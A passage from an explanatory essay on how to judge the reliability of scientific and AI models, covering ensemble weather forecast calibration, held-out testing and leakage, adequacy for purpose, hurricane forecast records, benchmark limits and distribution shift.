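4. For a new forecast of 18 degrees, give the range from 15.7 to 20.3.

The new case also has a score, although we don't know it yet. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, counting from the smallest. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the actual temperature falls inside the range. The same argument holds for a very inaccurate model, but its ranges would be wide.

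The method assumes that the 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probability of any pattern among them. This assumption fails if the new case comes from a different climate, a new instrument or a season that the other 99 didn't cover. If the errors follow a bell curve and then double in size, a range that used to contain the true value 90% of the time will contain it only about 59% of the time, and the procedure can't reveal the change until observations arrive.

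Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee concerns the average over all cases. If summer and winter days are equally common, ranges that contain the true value on 98% of summer days and 82% of winter days satisfy it, but someone who only needs winter forecasts would be badly served. *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (2023) notes that a small stated uncertainty should come with a small error, but a small error may come with a large stated uncertainty, because a very uncertain forecast is sometimes right by luck.

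### How well the estimates match the errors

Learned weather ensembles now do well by these measures. In forecasts for 2023, GenCast beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on more than 96% of the quantities compared, according to *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025). *FourCastNet 3* (2025) reports that GenCast's spread is mostly too wide and that the competing model FourCastNet 3 has a spread-to-error ratio close to 1. *U-Cast* (2026) ranks GenCast's spread among the best of the ensembles it compares. These findings are compatible because an ensemble can spread a little too much and still do better than most others.

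For the Aardvark ensemble, Almeida and colleagues measured a ratio of 1.03 one day ahead and 0.93 ten days ahead. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble began at 1.24 and settled just above 1. The learned ensemble was at least as good by this measure, but an ensemble can estimate the size of its errors well even when they are large. Aardvark's forecasts were considerably worse, with a CRPS 71% higher than ECMWF's on the first day and still 9 to 17% higher on the tenth.

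How well an ensemble's spread matches its error depends on the quantity being forecast. *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026) describes a learned ensemble for short-term rain forecasts whose spread is only 0.43 times its error. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) examines ensembles made by randomly changing a trained network's weights. Their spread matches the error at individual grid points, but for the average over the whole area it can be up to three times too large at ten days. This happens because each run is slightly too warm or too cold nearly everywhere. That offset is a small part of the variation at a single point, but it remains in the area average after the local variations cancel.

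Weather stations are a harder test than a reanalysis. Kocsis and Baran compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and its learned ensemble, AIFS-ENS, with wind measurements from 9,246 stations in the autumn of 2025. Both ensembles had far too little spread, especially in short-range forecasts, and the CRPS of AIFS-ENS was about 4% worse than that of the physics-based ensemble. Both did worse than a forecast made only from the station's 50 most recent observations. Part of the learned model's disadvantage may come from its coarser grid, which is about 30 km compared with 9 km.

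People can check a language model's probabilities in a similar way. If a model gives 90% confidence to a thousand answers, about 900 should be correct. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to the options in multiple-choice exam questions were off by an average of 0.7 percentage points after its initial training on text, and by 7.4 points after further training to make it a helpful assistant. The initial training rewards accurate probabilities for the next fragment of text, while the later training rewards answers that people prefer. These figures cover only one older model, one kind of question, and probabilities computed inside the network. When a chatbot writes "I'm 90% sure", the percentage is generated text, so people have to test it separately.

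*Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) proposes to reduce neural networks' overconfidence about unfamiliar inputs by letting them assign belief to a set of answers without dividing it among those answers. If a network gives 0.5 to "cat", 0.1 to "dog" and 0.4 to "cat or dog", the probability of a cat can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. The width of that range reflects missing knowledge, which a single figure of 0.7 would not show. Manchingal has also adapted the method to Llama 2, a language model from Meta. But the network learns these beliefs from data too, so users still have to check them against outcomes.

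### Reliable conclusions from models that invent things

In *From Hallucination to Reliability*, the philosopher Charles Rathkopf (2026) asks how scientists can rely on generative models, which sometimes produce detailed and plausible falsehoods. He defines a hallucination as an output that misrepresents the target, is not a deliberate simplification, and comes from the model's generating process rather than an error in its data. He thinks hallucinations are inevitable. There are about 10¹³⁰ possible proteins 100 amino acids long, so no data set could determine the right answer for all of them, and a model that generalises will sometimes be wrong.

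He answers that a whole workflow can be reliable even if the model inside it keeps hallucinating. One of his cases is AlphaFold 3, a diffusion model that extends AlphaFold 2's predictions to the molecules that proteins interact with. Some stretches of protein have no stable shape, and the model tends to hallucinate a compact one. The developers added training examples from an older model that predicts loose loops for these stretches, which reduced the problem but did not remove it.

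AlphaFold 3 also screens its output by generating many candidate structures and ranking them, using a part of the network trained to predict errors together with rules from chemistry. One rule penalises structures whose atoms overlap. Another favours structures that leave more of the protein exposed to its surroundings, because stretches with no fixed shape are usually exposed. The user receives the top candidate with a confidence score for each region. The developers checked on proteins outside the training data that low scores identify the stretches with no fixed shape.

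SEEDS, a diffusion model for weather, takes a few runs from a physics-based ensemble and generates hundreds more, typically 512 in total. It has no comparable filter, so some of these runs could be physically impossible, for instance if the temperature of a layer of air doesn't match its thickness. Rathkopf argues that a few bad runs do little harm because each contributes only a small part of the forecast. Scientists also correct the ensemble's biases. They test its probabilities against held-out data because rain in 30 of 100 runs doesn't by itself mean the chance of rain is 30%.

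The argument is stronger for AlphaFold 3, where scientists know what the typical hallucination looks like and have tested a way to flag it. For SEEDS, it holds only if bad members are rare and don't all err in the same direction, and the developers admit that they can't rule out hallucinations in individual members. Ramón Alvarado objects more generally that rigorous science requires knowing why a model fails. Rathkopf replies that it is enough to know under which conditions it fails, provided scientists understand the target well enough to build the filters. He accepts that without that understanding, a reliable workflow may be impossible. This is a serious limit for general-purpose AI systems, because their users can check a multiplication or a computer program but have no equivalent of the overlapping-atoms rule for screening career advice.

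### How large an error is and where it comes from

People can often correct the size of an uncertainty estimate without finding out what was wrong with it. Kocsis and Baran did this for the wind forecasts. For each station, they replaced the ensemble with a bell curve, cut off at zero, whose centre and width were

centre = a + b² × (ensemble mean)

width² = c² + d² × (ensemble variance)

They chose a, b, c and d to fit the previous 60 days of forecasts and observations. After the correction, both ensembles were much more accurate and their probabilities much better calibrated, and the physics-based one remained significantly better mainly in the first few days. The same four-number correction at each station worked for both a simulation and a neural network, without anyone having to know whether the original error came from the coarse grid, the starting state or a hill missing from the model.

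Finding the source of the uncertainty is much harder. Almeida and colleagues designed their ensemble to separate two sources. They added random noise where the network estimates the current state of the atmosphere from observations, and used dropout where it steps that estimate forward in time. With seven noise samples and seven dropout runs for each, they could compute how much of the variance came from each part. The observations accounted for only 13% of the variance at one day ahead and 4% at ten days, whereas in conventional ensembles the starting state is the main source of variance on the first day.

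When the researchers withheld the data from an important satellite instrument, the part of the uncertainty attributed to observations rose by 66 to 84% over the first four days, which suggests that it tracks something real. But in a control experiment with a slightly different training procedure, the first-day share was 25%, up from a comparable figure of 14%. The researchers therefore treat their figures for observations as lower bounds. An agency deciding between a new satellite and more training would want to know the actual share, which can't be determined from the good match between total spread and total error.

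The engineers with the ball could identify the drag coefficient as their largest known source of uncertainty and measure it better. But they were no better placed than the forecasters to identify errors in the form of the model, which they could only infer from the remaining gap. Knowing the source of an error matters most when conditions change. Someone who knows that an error comes from air resistance can work out what will happen on a mountain, where the air is thinner, but knowing only that past errors averaged six metres gives no way to tell whether they will stay the same there.

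## Testing models against observations they were not fitted to

A neural network with enough weights can match its training examples closely without learning anything that holds for other data. Grote, Genin and Sullivan give an extreme case in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, where a deep network trained on pure noise fits that noise closely but fails on the next sample. Engineers fitted the forecasting model AIFS to weather from 1979 to 2022, so a small error on those years would be weak evidence that its forecasts are good. For this reason, they held back 2023 for testing.

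Such tests come with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose a spam filter labels N test emails, and these are a random sample of the emails it will meet in use. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its measured accuracy differs from its true accuracy by δ or more is at most

2e^(−2Nδ²)

With 1,000 emails, the chance of being off by five percentage points or more is at most 1.3%. The formula doesn't depend on how the filter works, so the guarantee applies equally to an opaque network and a list of rules that anyone can read.

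The guarantee fails if people use the test emails to choose the filter. If 100 filters all guess at random, the best of them will typically get 62 or 63 of 100 test emails right, and a team that tried them all and reported only the best would wrongly think it had a filter that beats guessing. Grote and colleagues conclude that, strictly, a team can use a test set only once. The test cases also have to be independent of each other. Tuesday's weather resembles Monday's, so a year of daily forecasts provides less evidence than 365 independent tests.

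Even a perfect held-out test measures only average error under conditions like those in the data. Validation means checking whether the model is good enough for a stated purpose, which may involve other conditions or quantities. Jakeman and colleagues illustrate this with the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland. Scientists tune a model of the glacier to the recent speed of its surface, then validate it on how fast the grounding line, where the ice begins to float, has moved over the last decade. But they want it to predict how much ice the glacier will have lost by 2100. At each step the task gets harder and there are fewer data to check the model against.

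### Adequate for what?

Modellers usually know that parts of their model are false, so it makes little sense to ask whether observations confirm the model as a whole. It can also be dangerous, because people who took a good fit in one place as support for the whole model would also trust results that its simplifications make wrong. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, proposes that scientists test the narrower hypothesis that the model is adequate for a particular purpose.

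She distinguishes a model that succeeds once from one that is reliable. A model is adequate in a single instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose, which could happen by luck. It is adequate in a context of use if people who use it in a certain way, under certain circumstances, are very likely to achieve the purpose. In one of her examples, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use a model of storm surge, the rise in sea level that a hurricane causes, to find out whether the water at particular places will pass a dangerous level within 48 hours. The context of use includes those forecasters, how they prepare the model's inputs, a working power supply and today's climate.

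Adequacy therefore depends on the target, the user, the method, the circumstances and the goal together. A model with very accurate equations may be inadequate for explaining something because its users can't find the explanation in them. A predictive model may fail because one of its simplifications amplifies the usual errors in its starting data. The IFS upgrade made AIFS's forecasts worse by changing how its inputs were prepared, while the model and the atmosphere stayed the same.

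The best way to test whether a model is adequate is to try it on a sample of its intended uses. Engineers can do this with a model that predicts the output of a wind farm, but not with a model of how radioactive material would spread from a damaged reactor, because the test would require a real release. They can test that model on other materials in other places, but if those places are flat and the reactor stands among hills, a good result is only weak evidence that the model would work at the reactor.

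Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues had a similar problem with a model of the Rhine delta, which they built to rank water policies up to 2100. At most one of their climate scenarios will happen, so they instead checked whether the model put past water levels in important lakes on the correct side of the thresholds where damage begins. They also checked whether changing the dikes in the model reduced flood damage by amounts that experts found plausible. They considered the model's speed a strength, because they had to compare a great many policies within five years.

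Joel Katzav objects that the standard is too demanding for climate models, since nobody can establish that they predict long-term change to within a given margin. He would ask only whether their results are real possibilities. Parker replies that revealing possibilities is itself a purpose, and that the evidence may be good enough for it. That seems right, but this easier purpose is less useful, since a city that knows only that a two-metre rise in sea level is possible doesn't know how high to build its sea wall.

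Climate scientists already judge models separately for each purpose to some extent. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how they gave some latest-generation models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but did not do so when estimating certain other variables.

### Tests that an inadequate model would fail

Suppose the water passes the dangerous level in only 2% of forecast periods. A surge model that always predicts safety would still match 98% of a year's observations, so that level of agreement is no evidence that a model can predict dangerous water levels.

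The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if it would very probably have exposed an error that was there. In *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence* (2004), she argues that finding no error is a good indication that there is none only if the test was severe. A severe test of the surge model would use dangerous surges, since correct predictions on even a thousand calm days would be almost no evidence that it catches them. If the model missed a fifth of dangerous surges, its chance of getting 20 in a row right would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, so 20 successes in a row would be strong evidence that it misses fewer than a fifth.

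Parker (2008), in *Computer simulation through an error-statistical lens*, applied Mayo's idea to simulations. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, she complained that evaluation often amounts to "little more than side-by-side comparisons of simulation output and observational data", with hardly any argument about what a good match shows. She wanted scientists to list the typical errors and check for each one. Much of that list for a simulation follows from how people built it, including the grid, the parameters and the physics they left out, while learned models need a different list, which researchers are still adding to.

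### Hurricanes, 2023 to 2026

Weather forecasters can run severe tests of predictive skill more easily than almost anyone, because they publish forecasts before the weather happens. The test that made learned models famous instead used historical weather, and Google DeepMind published its results for GraphCast in November 2023. Scientific American's *AI Weather Forecasting Can't Replace Humans* (2024) reports that GraphCast did as well as the IFS or better in 90% of the test cases. GraphCast had also run in real time that September, when Hurricane Lee was moving up the Atlantic. Six days before landfall, forecasters were confident that Lee would go to Canada and not New England. GraphCast had predicted this three days earlier. A single storm proves little, but no one could have fitted the model to it.

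GraphCast was weaker at predicting storm strength and rainfall. Its successors have mostly overcome this for hurricanes. The model described in Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) was trained on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and expert records of almost 5,000 storms. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts of track, strength and wind extent were on average about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The National Hurricane Center has used it since the 2025 season, when it helped forecasters predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and strike Jamaica. Semafor's *Google weather AI’s ‘gobsmacking’ hurricane forecasts* (2025) ranks it best of 11 models that year, with the US weather service's physics-based model last.

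The 2026 season shows why the purpose matters. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives scores for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September, compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center. DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors of any publicly available model and beat the Center's official track forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days. Its forecasts of storm strength were only about as accurate as the official ones. The best strength forecasts came from HCCA, a method that combines several models and corrects their biases as the season goes on.

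ECMWF's learned model had an even more uneven record. Its track forecasts in 2025 were about as good as DeepMind's and better than those of the physics-based IFS, but its strength forecasts were worse than using the average for past storms. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the strength error to a third of what it had been in tests on the 2025 storms. Those storms had already happened, so a coming season will be a more severe test. The correction applies only to the single forecast, not yet to the ensemble, which professional forecasters rely on more.

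Google DeepMind's model predicts hurricane strength well on a 28 km grid, about as coarse as AIFS's grid of roughly 30 km. A coarse grid therefore doesn't by itself prevent good forecasts of strength, even though the violent winds around a hurricane's eye cover a small area. Google DeepMind calls the reason for its model's success an open research question. Part of the reason may be that the model trained on storm records containing measured wind speeds.

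Forecasters also care whether predictions stay steady from one run to the next. In early September 2026, Hurricane Lowell's track shifted east towards the Hawaiian islands of Kauaʻi and Niʻihau. DeepMind's model had by far the smallest average error for the storm, but its predictions jumped around before settling on the eastward trend. The Center moved its forecast gradually, and Franklin thought it had settled on the track sooner. Someone who has to decide on an evacuation may do better with a steadier but slightly less accurate forecast, because ordering people out and calling them back has consequences that average track error doesn't measure.

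### Why squared error rewards blurred forecasts

The choice of score can also favour the wrong model, as squared error did with AIFS's blurred cloud cover. For example, a storm might be certain to bring winds of 100 km/h to one of two towns and 20 km/h to the other, with an even chance of each town getting the stronger winds. A forecaster who guesses which town that will be is exactly right half the time and off by 80 km/h in both towns the other half, so the total squared error is either 0 or 12,800 and averages 6,400. A forecaster who predicts 60 km/h for both towns is always off by 40 km/h in each, which halves the average error to 3,200 even though the predicted weather can't occur.

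The same thing happens over many days. Let s be the standard deviation of the forecasts, o that of the observations, and r the correlation between them. If the forecasts have the right average, then

mean squared error = s² + o² − 2rso

Suppose daily temperatures have a standard deviation of 5 degrees and ten-day forecasts have a correlation of 0.6 with them. If the forecasts vary as much as the real temperatures, their mean squared error is 25 + 25 − 30 = 20. The error is smallest when the forecasts' standard deviation equals the correlation times that of the temperatures, which is 3 degrees, and it is then 9 + 25 − 18 = 16. A network trained on squared error will therefore learn to predict too little variation, especially at longer range, where the correlation is lower. At a correlation of 0.5, forecasts with realistic variation score no better than predicting the average temperature every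 day.

This matters a lot to someone who wants to know how often the wind will exceed 100 km/h, but it isn't a defect for someone who only wants the best single guess at tomorrow's temperature. Ensembles avoid the conflict because scores such as the CRPS improve when the spread of the runs matches reality.

### What "realistic" should mean

Critics of learned weather models often call their forecasts unrealistic, as with the blurred storm, but the word covers several complaints. Ben-Bouallègue (2026) distinguishes three kinds of realism in *What is a realistic forecast?*. Functional realism means being close to what happened on each occasion. Structural realism means having the same statistical character as the observations over many occasions, such as the same average and variation. Physical realism means being possible under the laws of nature. Forecasters already routinely measure the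 first two. For physical realism, he proposes "falsification", his term for rejecting any forecast that contradicts established physics.

A forecast can be realistic in some ways but not others. When Storm Ciarán struck Europe in 2023, learned models captured its track well but generally underestimated its strongest winds and sometimes misrepresented the processes that strengthened it. Physics-based forecasts obey the laws of motion to a good approximation, but they can still be biased and miss the storm.

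Ben-Bouallègue also argues that perfect structural realism would guarantee physical realism, because any forecast drawn from the same distribution as real weather could have happened. This holds only if the whole distribution matches, including every relation between variables. A network could get the averages right for both total and convective rain and still sometimes forecast more convective rain than total rain, as an early version of AIFS did. The usual diagnostic scores might not reveal this error, because most are computed on only a few variables at a time.

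He concedes that physical realism is sometimes more desirable than necessary, since simulations contain artefacts too and forecasters accept them. He thinks realism matters more in a learned model because nobody can read the rules it has inferred, and that it matters most when scientists use a model to explore how the atmosphere works or to project a climate unlike that of the training data. There is no agreed way to measure physical realism yet.

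### Disturbing a simulated atmosphere

One way to test whether a network has learned physics is to give it situations that no weather archive contains. In 2024 Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam did this with Pangu-Weather, Huawei's learned weather model. They started with a steady, time-averaged atmosphere, which never occurs in real weather, and added local disturbances whose effects meteorologists know from theory.

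When researchers heated the air over part of the tropics in a learned weather model, waves spread into higher latitudes as expected. When they changed only the height of a pressure surface, the winds came into balance with it in about six hours. A patch of low pressure over the subtropical Atlantic grew into a hurricane if it was deeper than about 5 hectopascals (roughly half a percent of normal air pressure). It didn't grow if they removed all the air's moisture, which supplies a real hurricane's energy. A network that had only memorised typical sequences of weather maps would have been unlikely to pass all these tests.

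The same network, Pangu-Weather, failed another test. In a real atmosphere, a very small disturbance grows extremely fast at first, so no amount of measurement would allow accurate forecasts months ahead. In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig started the network from nearly identical states and found that it didn't reproduce this rapid early growth. If its results were right, forecasts could keep improving without limit as measurements got better. When the starting states differed by as much as today's measurement errors, the network behaved much like a physics-based model.

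So Pangu-Weather could be adequate for forecasting from today's observations but quite inadequate for advising a space agency on the value of a much more precise satellite. An ordinary held-out test wouldn't reveal the difference, because every case starts with errors of today's size.

Higgs (2026) describes a related check that doesn't need an invented atmosphere. Researchers compute how much a network's prediction of a storm's strength would change if they slightly altered each input. Meteorologists have long calculated such sensitivities for simulations, so they can compare the two sets and see whether the network responds to the same features of the weather as the simulation.

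### When test data leak into training

A held-out test loses its value if information about the test cases reaches the model during training. This is called leakage, and it can happen even when the training data contains none of the test cases. If engineers had held out random days from ERA5 instead of a whole year, AIFS would have trained on the day before and the day after almost every test day. It could then have scored well partly by memorizing particular weather systems.

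In a 2023 survey, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 scientific fields. They looked closely at civil war prediction, where several papers had reported that complex machine-learning models greatly outperformed logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method that political scientists had used for decades. In one of these papers, researchers had filled gaps in the training and test data together, so the filled-in values carried information about where wars had broken out. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression.

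Like a learned model, a simulation can score misleadingly well when modellers evaluate it against the same observations they used to tune it. But a simulation has few adjustable numbers compared with a neural network, and equations fix much of its behaviour, so it is less able to memorise those observations.

### When the competition is too weak

A model can also look good because researchers compared it with a poor baseline. Suppose a neural network predicts a two-dimensional fluid flow in one second with an error of 1%, while a standard simulation takes 100 seconds with an error of 0.01%. If the simulation's method is second-order, making its grid and time step ten times coarser raises its error a hundredfold, to 1%. This also cuts the work by a factor of ten in each of two directions and in time, or a thousandfold altogether. The simulation then takes a tenth of a second, so the network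 is ten times slower at equal accuracy.

Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim looked for mistakes like this in research that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluids and related problems. In 2024 they reported that 60 of 76 articles (79%) claiming to beat a standard numerical method had used a weak baseline. Either the comparison wasn't at equal accuracy or equal running time, or the numerical method was inefficient for the problem.

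The hurricane scores are more convincing because they compare DeepMind's model with strong alternatives. If DeepMind had compared it only with the US weather service's model, which came last in 2025, it would have looked outstanding at everything. The comparison with HCCA shows that forecasters had a better tool for predicting storm strength.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Suppose two thermometers always agree in the data, and the quantity to predict equals their common reading. A model that uses only the left thermometer will have zero error on any held-out test from that data, and so will a model that uses only the right one or a model that averages the two. If the left thermometer later breaks, the first model is useless, the second is still perfect, and the third is somewhere in between. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the data and the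 test don't determine which of several different models training will produce.

In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. On the ordinary test, all scored about 76%, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. No one could have used the ordinary test to pick the classifiers that would do best on pixelated photographs.

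Sometimes all the models find the same misleading pattern. Grote and colleagues mention networks that classify diseases from notes in the margins of medical images. These networks work in any hospital where staff write the notes the same way.

Simulations can be underspecified too. In the SIR model, early cases of an epidemic grow at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus the removal rate. A transmission rate of 0.4 per day with a removal rate of 0.2 fits the first weeks just as well as 0.3 with 0.1, since both give growth of 0.2. But if behaviour doesn't change, about 80% of the population eventually catches the disease with the first pair of rates and 94% with the second. Doctors can find out which pair is right by measuring whether patients stay infected for five days or ten. Engineers usually have no such measurement for a neural network, so they have to devise a stress test that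 separates the candidate models, and they can only do that for differences they have thought of.

### From benchmark scores to real work

Parker's question is hard to answer for general-purpose AI systems because they have no single intended purpose. Companies mostly compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single figure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The group has also tested models on its own staff's work, judging the results by the standard it expects of employees.

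Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models Epoch tested in November 2026 met the standard for employees. The top two on the index were OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

A month earlier, the previous versions had scored about the same on both measures. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 164. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports 65% for both on the work tasks, so even the leading models missed about a third of what Epoch's marking scheme asked for. Lee also shows that the similar index totals hid opposite strengths. GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics but trailed Fable in software engineering, 164 to 167, so the total would have misled someone choosing a model to write programs.

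Hong and colleagues give several reasons why a model's benchmark scores can differ from its performance on real work. Designers often choose tasks that distinguish new models from older ones, but those tasks may not distinguish models from competent people. Designers also prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train their models for the benchmark itself. Some benchmarks are also faulty. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention that of eight benchmarks Epoch had just reviewed, one passed, three were flawed and four came with too little information to judge.

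Epoch's tests are closer to what Parker calls direct testing, but only for people whose work resembles Epoch's. The October round had 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. With so few tasks, scoring zero instead of 80% on one lowers the average by about 7 points, so a modest gap between two models could come from a single task. The results are good evidence that a model can top the index and still fall short of what an employer expects, but much weaker evidence about which model a hospital or law firm should choose.

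In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) argues that adequacy for purpose can stop being a useful standard for data when different people produce and use them. The paper's example comes from research on microbes, but benchmarks and general-purpose models seem to have the same problem. The developer can't know all the purposes people will have, and the user usually can't see what the model trained on or whether the test questions were included. A law firm can still do on a small scale what Epoch did, by giving the model a sample of old cases the firm has never published and having its own lawyers grade the results without knowing who wrote them.

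## Relying on past success when conditions change

A law firm that tests an AI system on its old cases wants to know how the system will do on new ones. We can write its reasoning as an argument:

- The system gave good answers in nearly all the old cases.
- The new cases resemble the old ones in the respects that matter.
- So the system will give good answers in nearly all the new cases.

The firm can establish the first premise by counting. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is harder to establish. Every new case differs from the old ones in some way, if only in its date, and someone has to judge which differences matter. Computational reliabilism has the same difficulty, since it treats a history of correct results as one of the main reasons to believe a program. Grote and colleagues mention a refinement by Stefan Buijsman, who requires a process to be reliable only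 in circumstances similar enough to the present ones. This limit is sensible, but people still need a way to tell which circumstances are similar enough.

### How much a clean record shows

The earlier calculation for 300 random cases without a failure works for any number of cases. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent cases contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. We want the highest error rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time, so we solve

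(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. So

p ≈ 3/n

With 95% confidence, then, the error rate is below 3% after 100 cases without an error, and below 0.6% after 500.

In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne creams without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks only a weekly sample.

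If the physicians find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 3% when the system starts prescribing without prior approval, and 0.6% when the physicians stop reviewing every decision. These bounds would be reassuring about common mistakes but not about rare, serious ones. If one prescription in a thousand endangered a patient, there would still be a 61% chance that none of the first 500 did.

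The bound covers only errors that the physicians would notice, in patients like the first 500. People who sign up early may be younger or have milder acne than those who come later. If only ten of the first 500 are over 50, finding no errors among those ten is compatible with an error rate of up to 26% in that age group.

The bound also applies to only one version of the system. If the company updates the model after the 400th patient, only the last 100 cases test the new version, so the bound at the 500th patient is 3%, not 0.6%. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires written approval signed by all parties before the company can change its safety protocol. But approval doesn't measure how often an updated model makes mistakes, so a regulator who wanted the bound to hold would still have to restart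 the count. Developers of general-purpose AI systems replace their models every few months, so a long record often belongs to a model that people no longer use.

Unlike the first 500 cases, the weekly sample protects patients against later changes. If physicians check 20 prescriptions a week and the error rate jumps to 5%, they have a 64% chance of seeing an error in the first week and a 98% chance within four weeks.

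### Kinds of distribution shift

A learned model's error rate depends on how often each input x occurs, written P(x), and on how likely each outcome y is for a given input, written P(y | x). A distribution shift can change either.

Statisticians call a change in P(x) alone covariate shift. *No Epoch Like the Present* (Stanley-Clamp, Christensen et al., 2026) gives the seasons as an example. Summer air is warmer and moister than winter air, but both obey the same physical laws. A model fitted to winter data can still fail in summer, because it may have matched the effects of those laws only for winter air.

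When P(y | x) changes, the same input makes an outcome more or less likely than it did before. Grote and colleagues mention that COVID-19 mutated until many of its early symptoms no longer helped to predict who had it. More data from the first months of the pandemic wouldn't have prepared a diagnostic model for this change.

Outcomes may also become more or less common. Suppose a test detects 90% of people who have a disease and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. In a clinic where half the patients have the disease, 90% of positive results are correct. If a town then uses the test to screen everyone, and 1% of residents have the disease, only about 8% of positive results are correct, even though the test's error rates for sick and healthy people haven't changed.

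Sometimes people cause the shift by using the model, which researchers call performativity. If an epidemic model predicts a large wave of infections and the government responds with a lockdown, the wave may never come. People may also look for a model's mistakes on purpose. A spammer can rewrite an email until it gets past the filter, so the filter's accuracy on last month's emails is weak evidence of how well it will work against that spammer.

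People can detect covariate shift from the inputs alone, before any outcomes arrive. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues measure it with the energy distance:

energy distance = 2 × average distance between the groups − average distance within group 1 − average distance within group 2

The energy distance between two groups is twice the average difference between readings from different groups, minus the average difference between two random readings within each group. If winter temperatures are 0 or 2 degrees, equally often, and summer temperatures are 20 or 22, readings from different seasons differ by 20 degrees on average and readings from the same season by 1, so the energy distance is 40 − 1 − 1 = 38. For two identical groups it is zero. In a comparison of the global atmosphere of 1979 to 1988 with later periods, the evidence of a shift grew stronger the later the period. But comparing inputs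 may miss a change in P(y | x), the probability of an outcome given the inputs, which people can detect reliably only by checking outcomes.

### Why physical laws carry over and tuned parameters may not

A stone dropped from a cliff falls 4.9t² metres in t seconds. Someone who doesn't know this law might fit a straight line to measurements from the first second. The best line is 4.9t − 0.82, which is never off by more than 0.82 metres during that second. But at three seconds it gives 13.9 metres, when the stone has fallen 44.1. A more flexible curve could match the first second almost perfectly and still be wrong at three, because the data don't determine what happens after the first second. A physicist can use the law at three seconds because gravity stays the same on the way down, and knows the law will start to fail once the stone falls fast enough for air resistance to matter.

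Conservation laws help climate scientists in the same way. Water vapour releases heat when it condenses, and rainfall of 1 mm a day, averaged over the globe, heats the air by about 29 watts per square metre. In any climate, the air has to lose that energy, mostly by radiating it away. A simulation that enforces this rule can't produce much more rain in a warmer world unless the air also loses much more heat. A network trained only on today's weather might break this rule in a warmer climate.

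Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues (2026) propose a common set of tests for simulations, learned models and hybrids in *ClimateBench v2.0*. Since nobody can yet check a projection for 2050, they require every model to pass a set of physical tests first, and call adherence to physical laws their "primary surrogate for trustworthiness". Simulations must pass these tests too, and many of the 60 existing climate models they tried failed at least one, for example because their energy budget didn't balance well enough.

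They also point out that some cloud schemes assume clouds are much smaller than a grid cell, which was reasonable for cells 100 km wide but isn't for cells 10 km wide. Like Kawamleh, they worry about simulations tuned to the present climate. Conservation laws don't remove that problem, because low clouds could either thin or thicken as the world warms and energy would still be conserved, but the amount of warming would differ. A cloud parameter tuned to today's weather therefore relies on past success in much the same way as a network's weights do.

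### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Researchers can test extrapolation by training a model without the extreme cases and then checking whether it can predict them. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, a learned weather model that takes little compute to train. From ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015, they removed every moment when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. (Normal pressure is about 1,013, and stronger storms have lower pressure at the centre.) This removed roughly all tropical cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the top three on the hurricane scale.

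The cut removed a quarter of the data, and that loss alone might have made the forecasts worse. So the researchers made another training set by removing a quarter of the data at random while keeping the strong storms. They also used the full data, a set that lacked strong storms only in the western Pacific, and a set that lacked them only in the North Atlantic. They trained five networks on each set and tested all 25 on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, which had pressures below 970 hectopascals.

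The networks trained on the full data or the randomly reduced data forecast strong tropical cyclones fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated the storms' intensity. The networks trained without strong tropical cyclones rarely forecast pressures below 980 hectopascals. When a storm was already stronger than any in their training data at the start of a forecast, these networks predicted that it would weaken.

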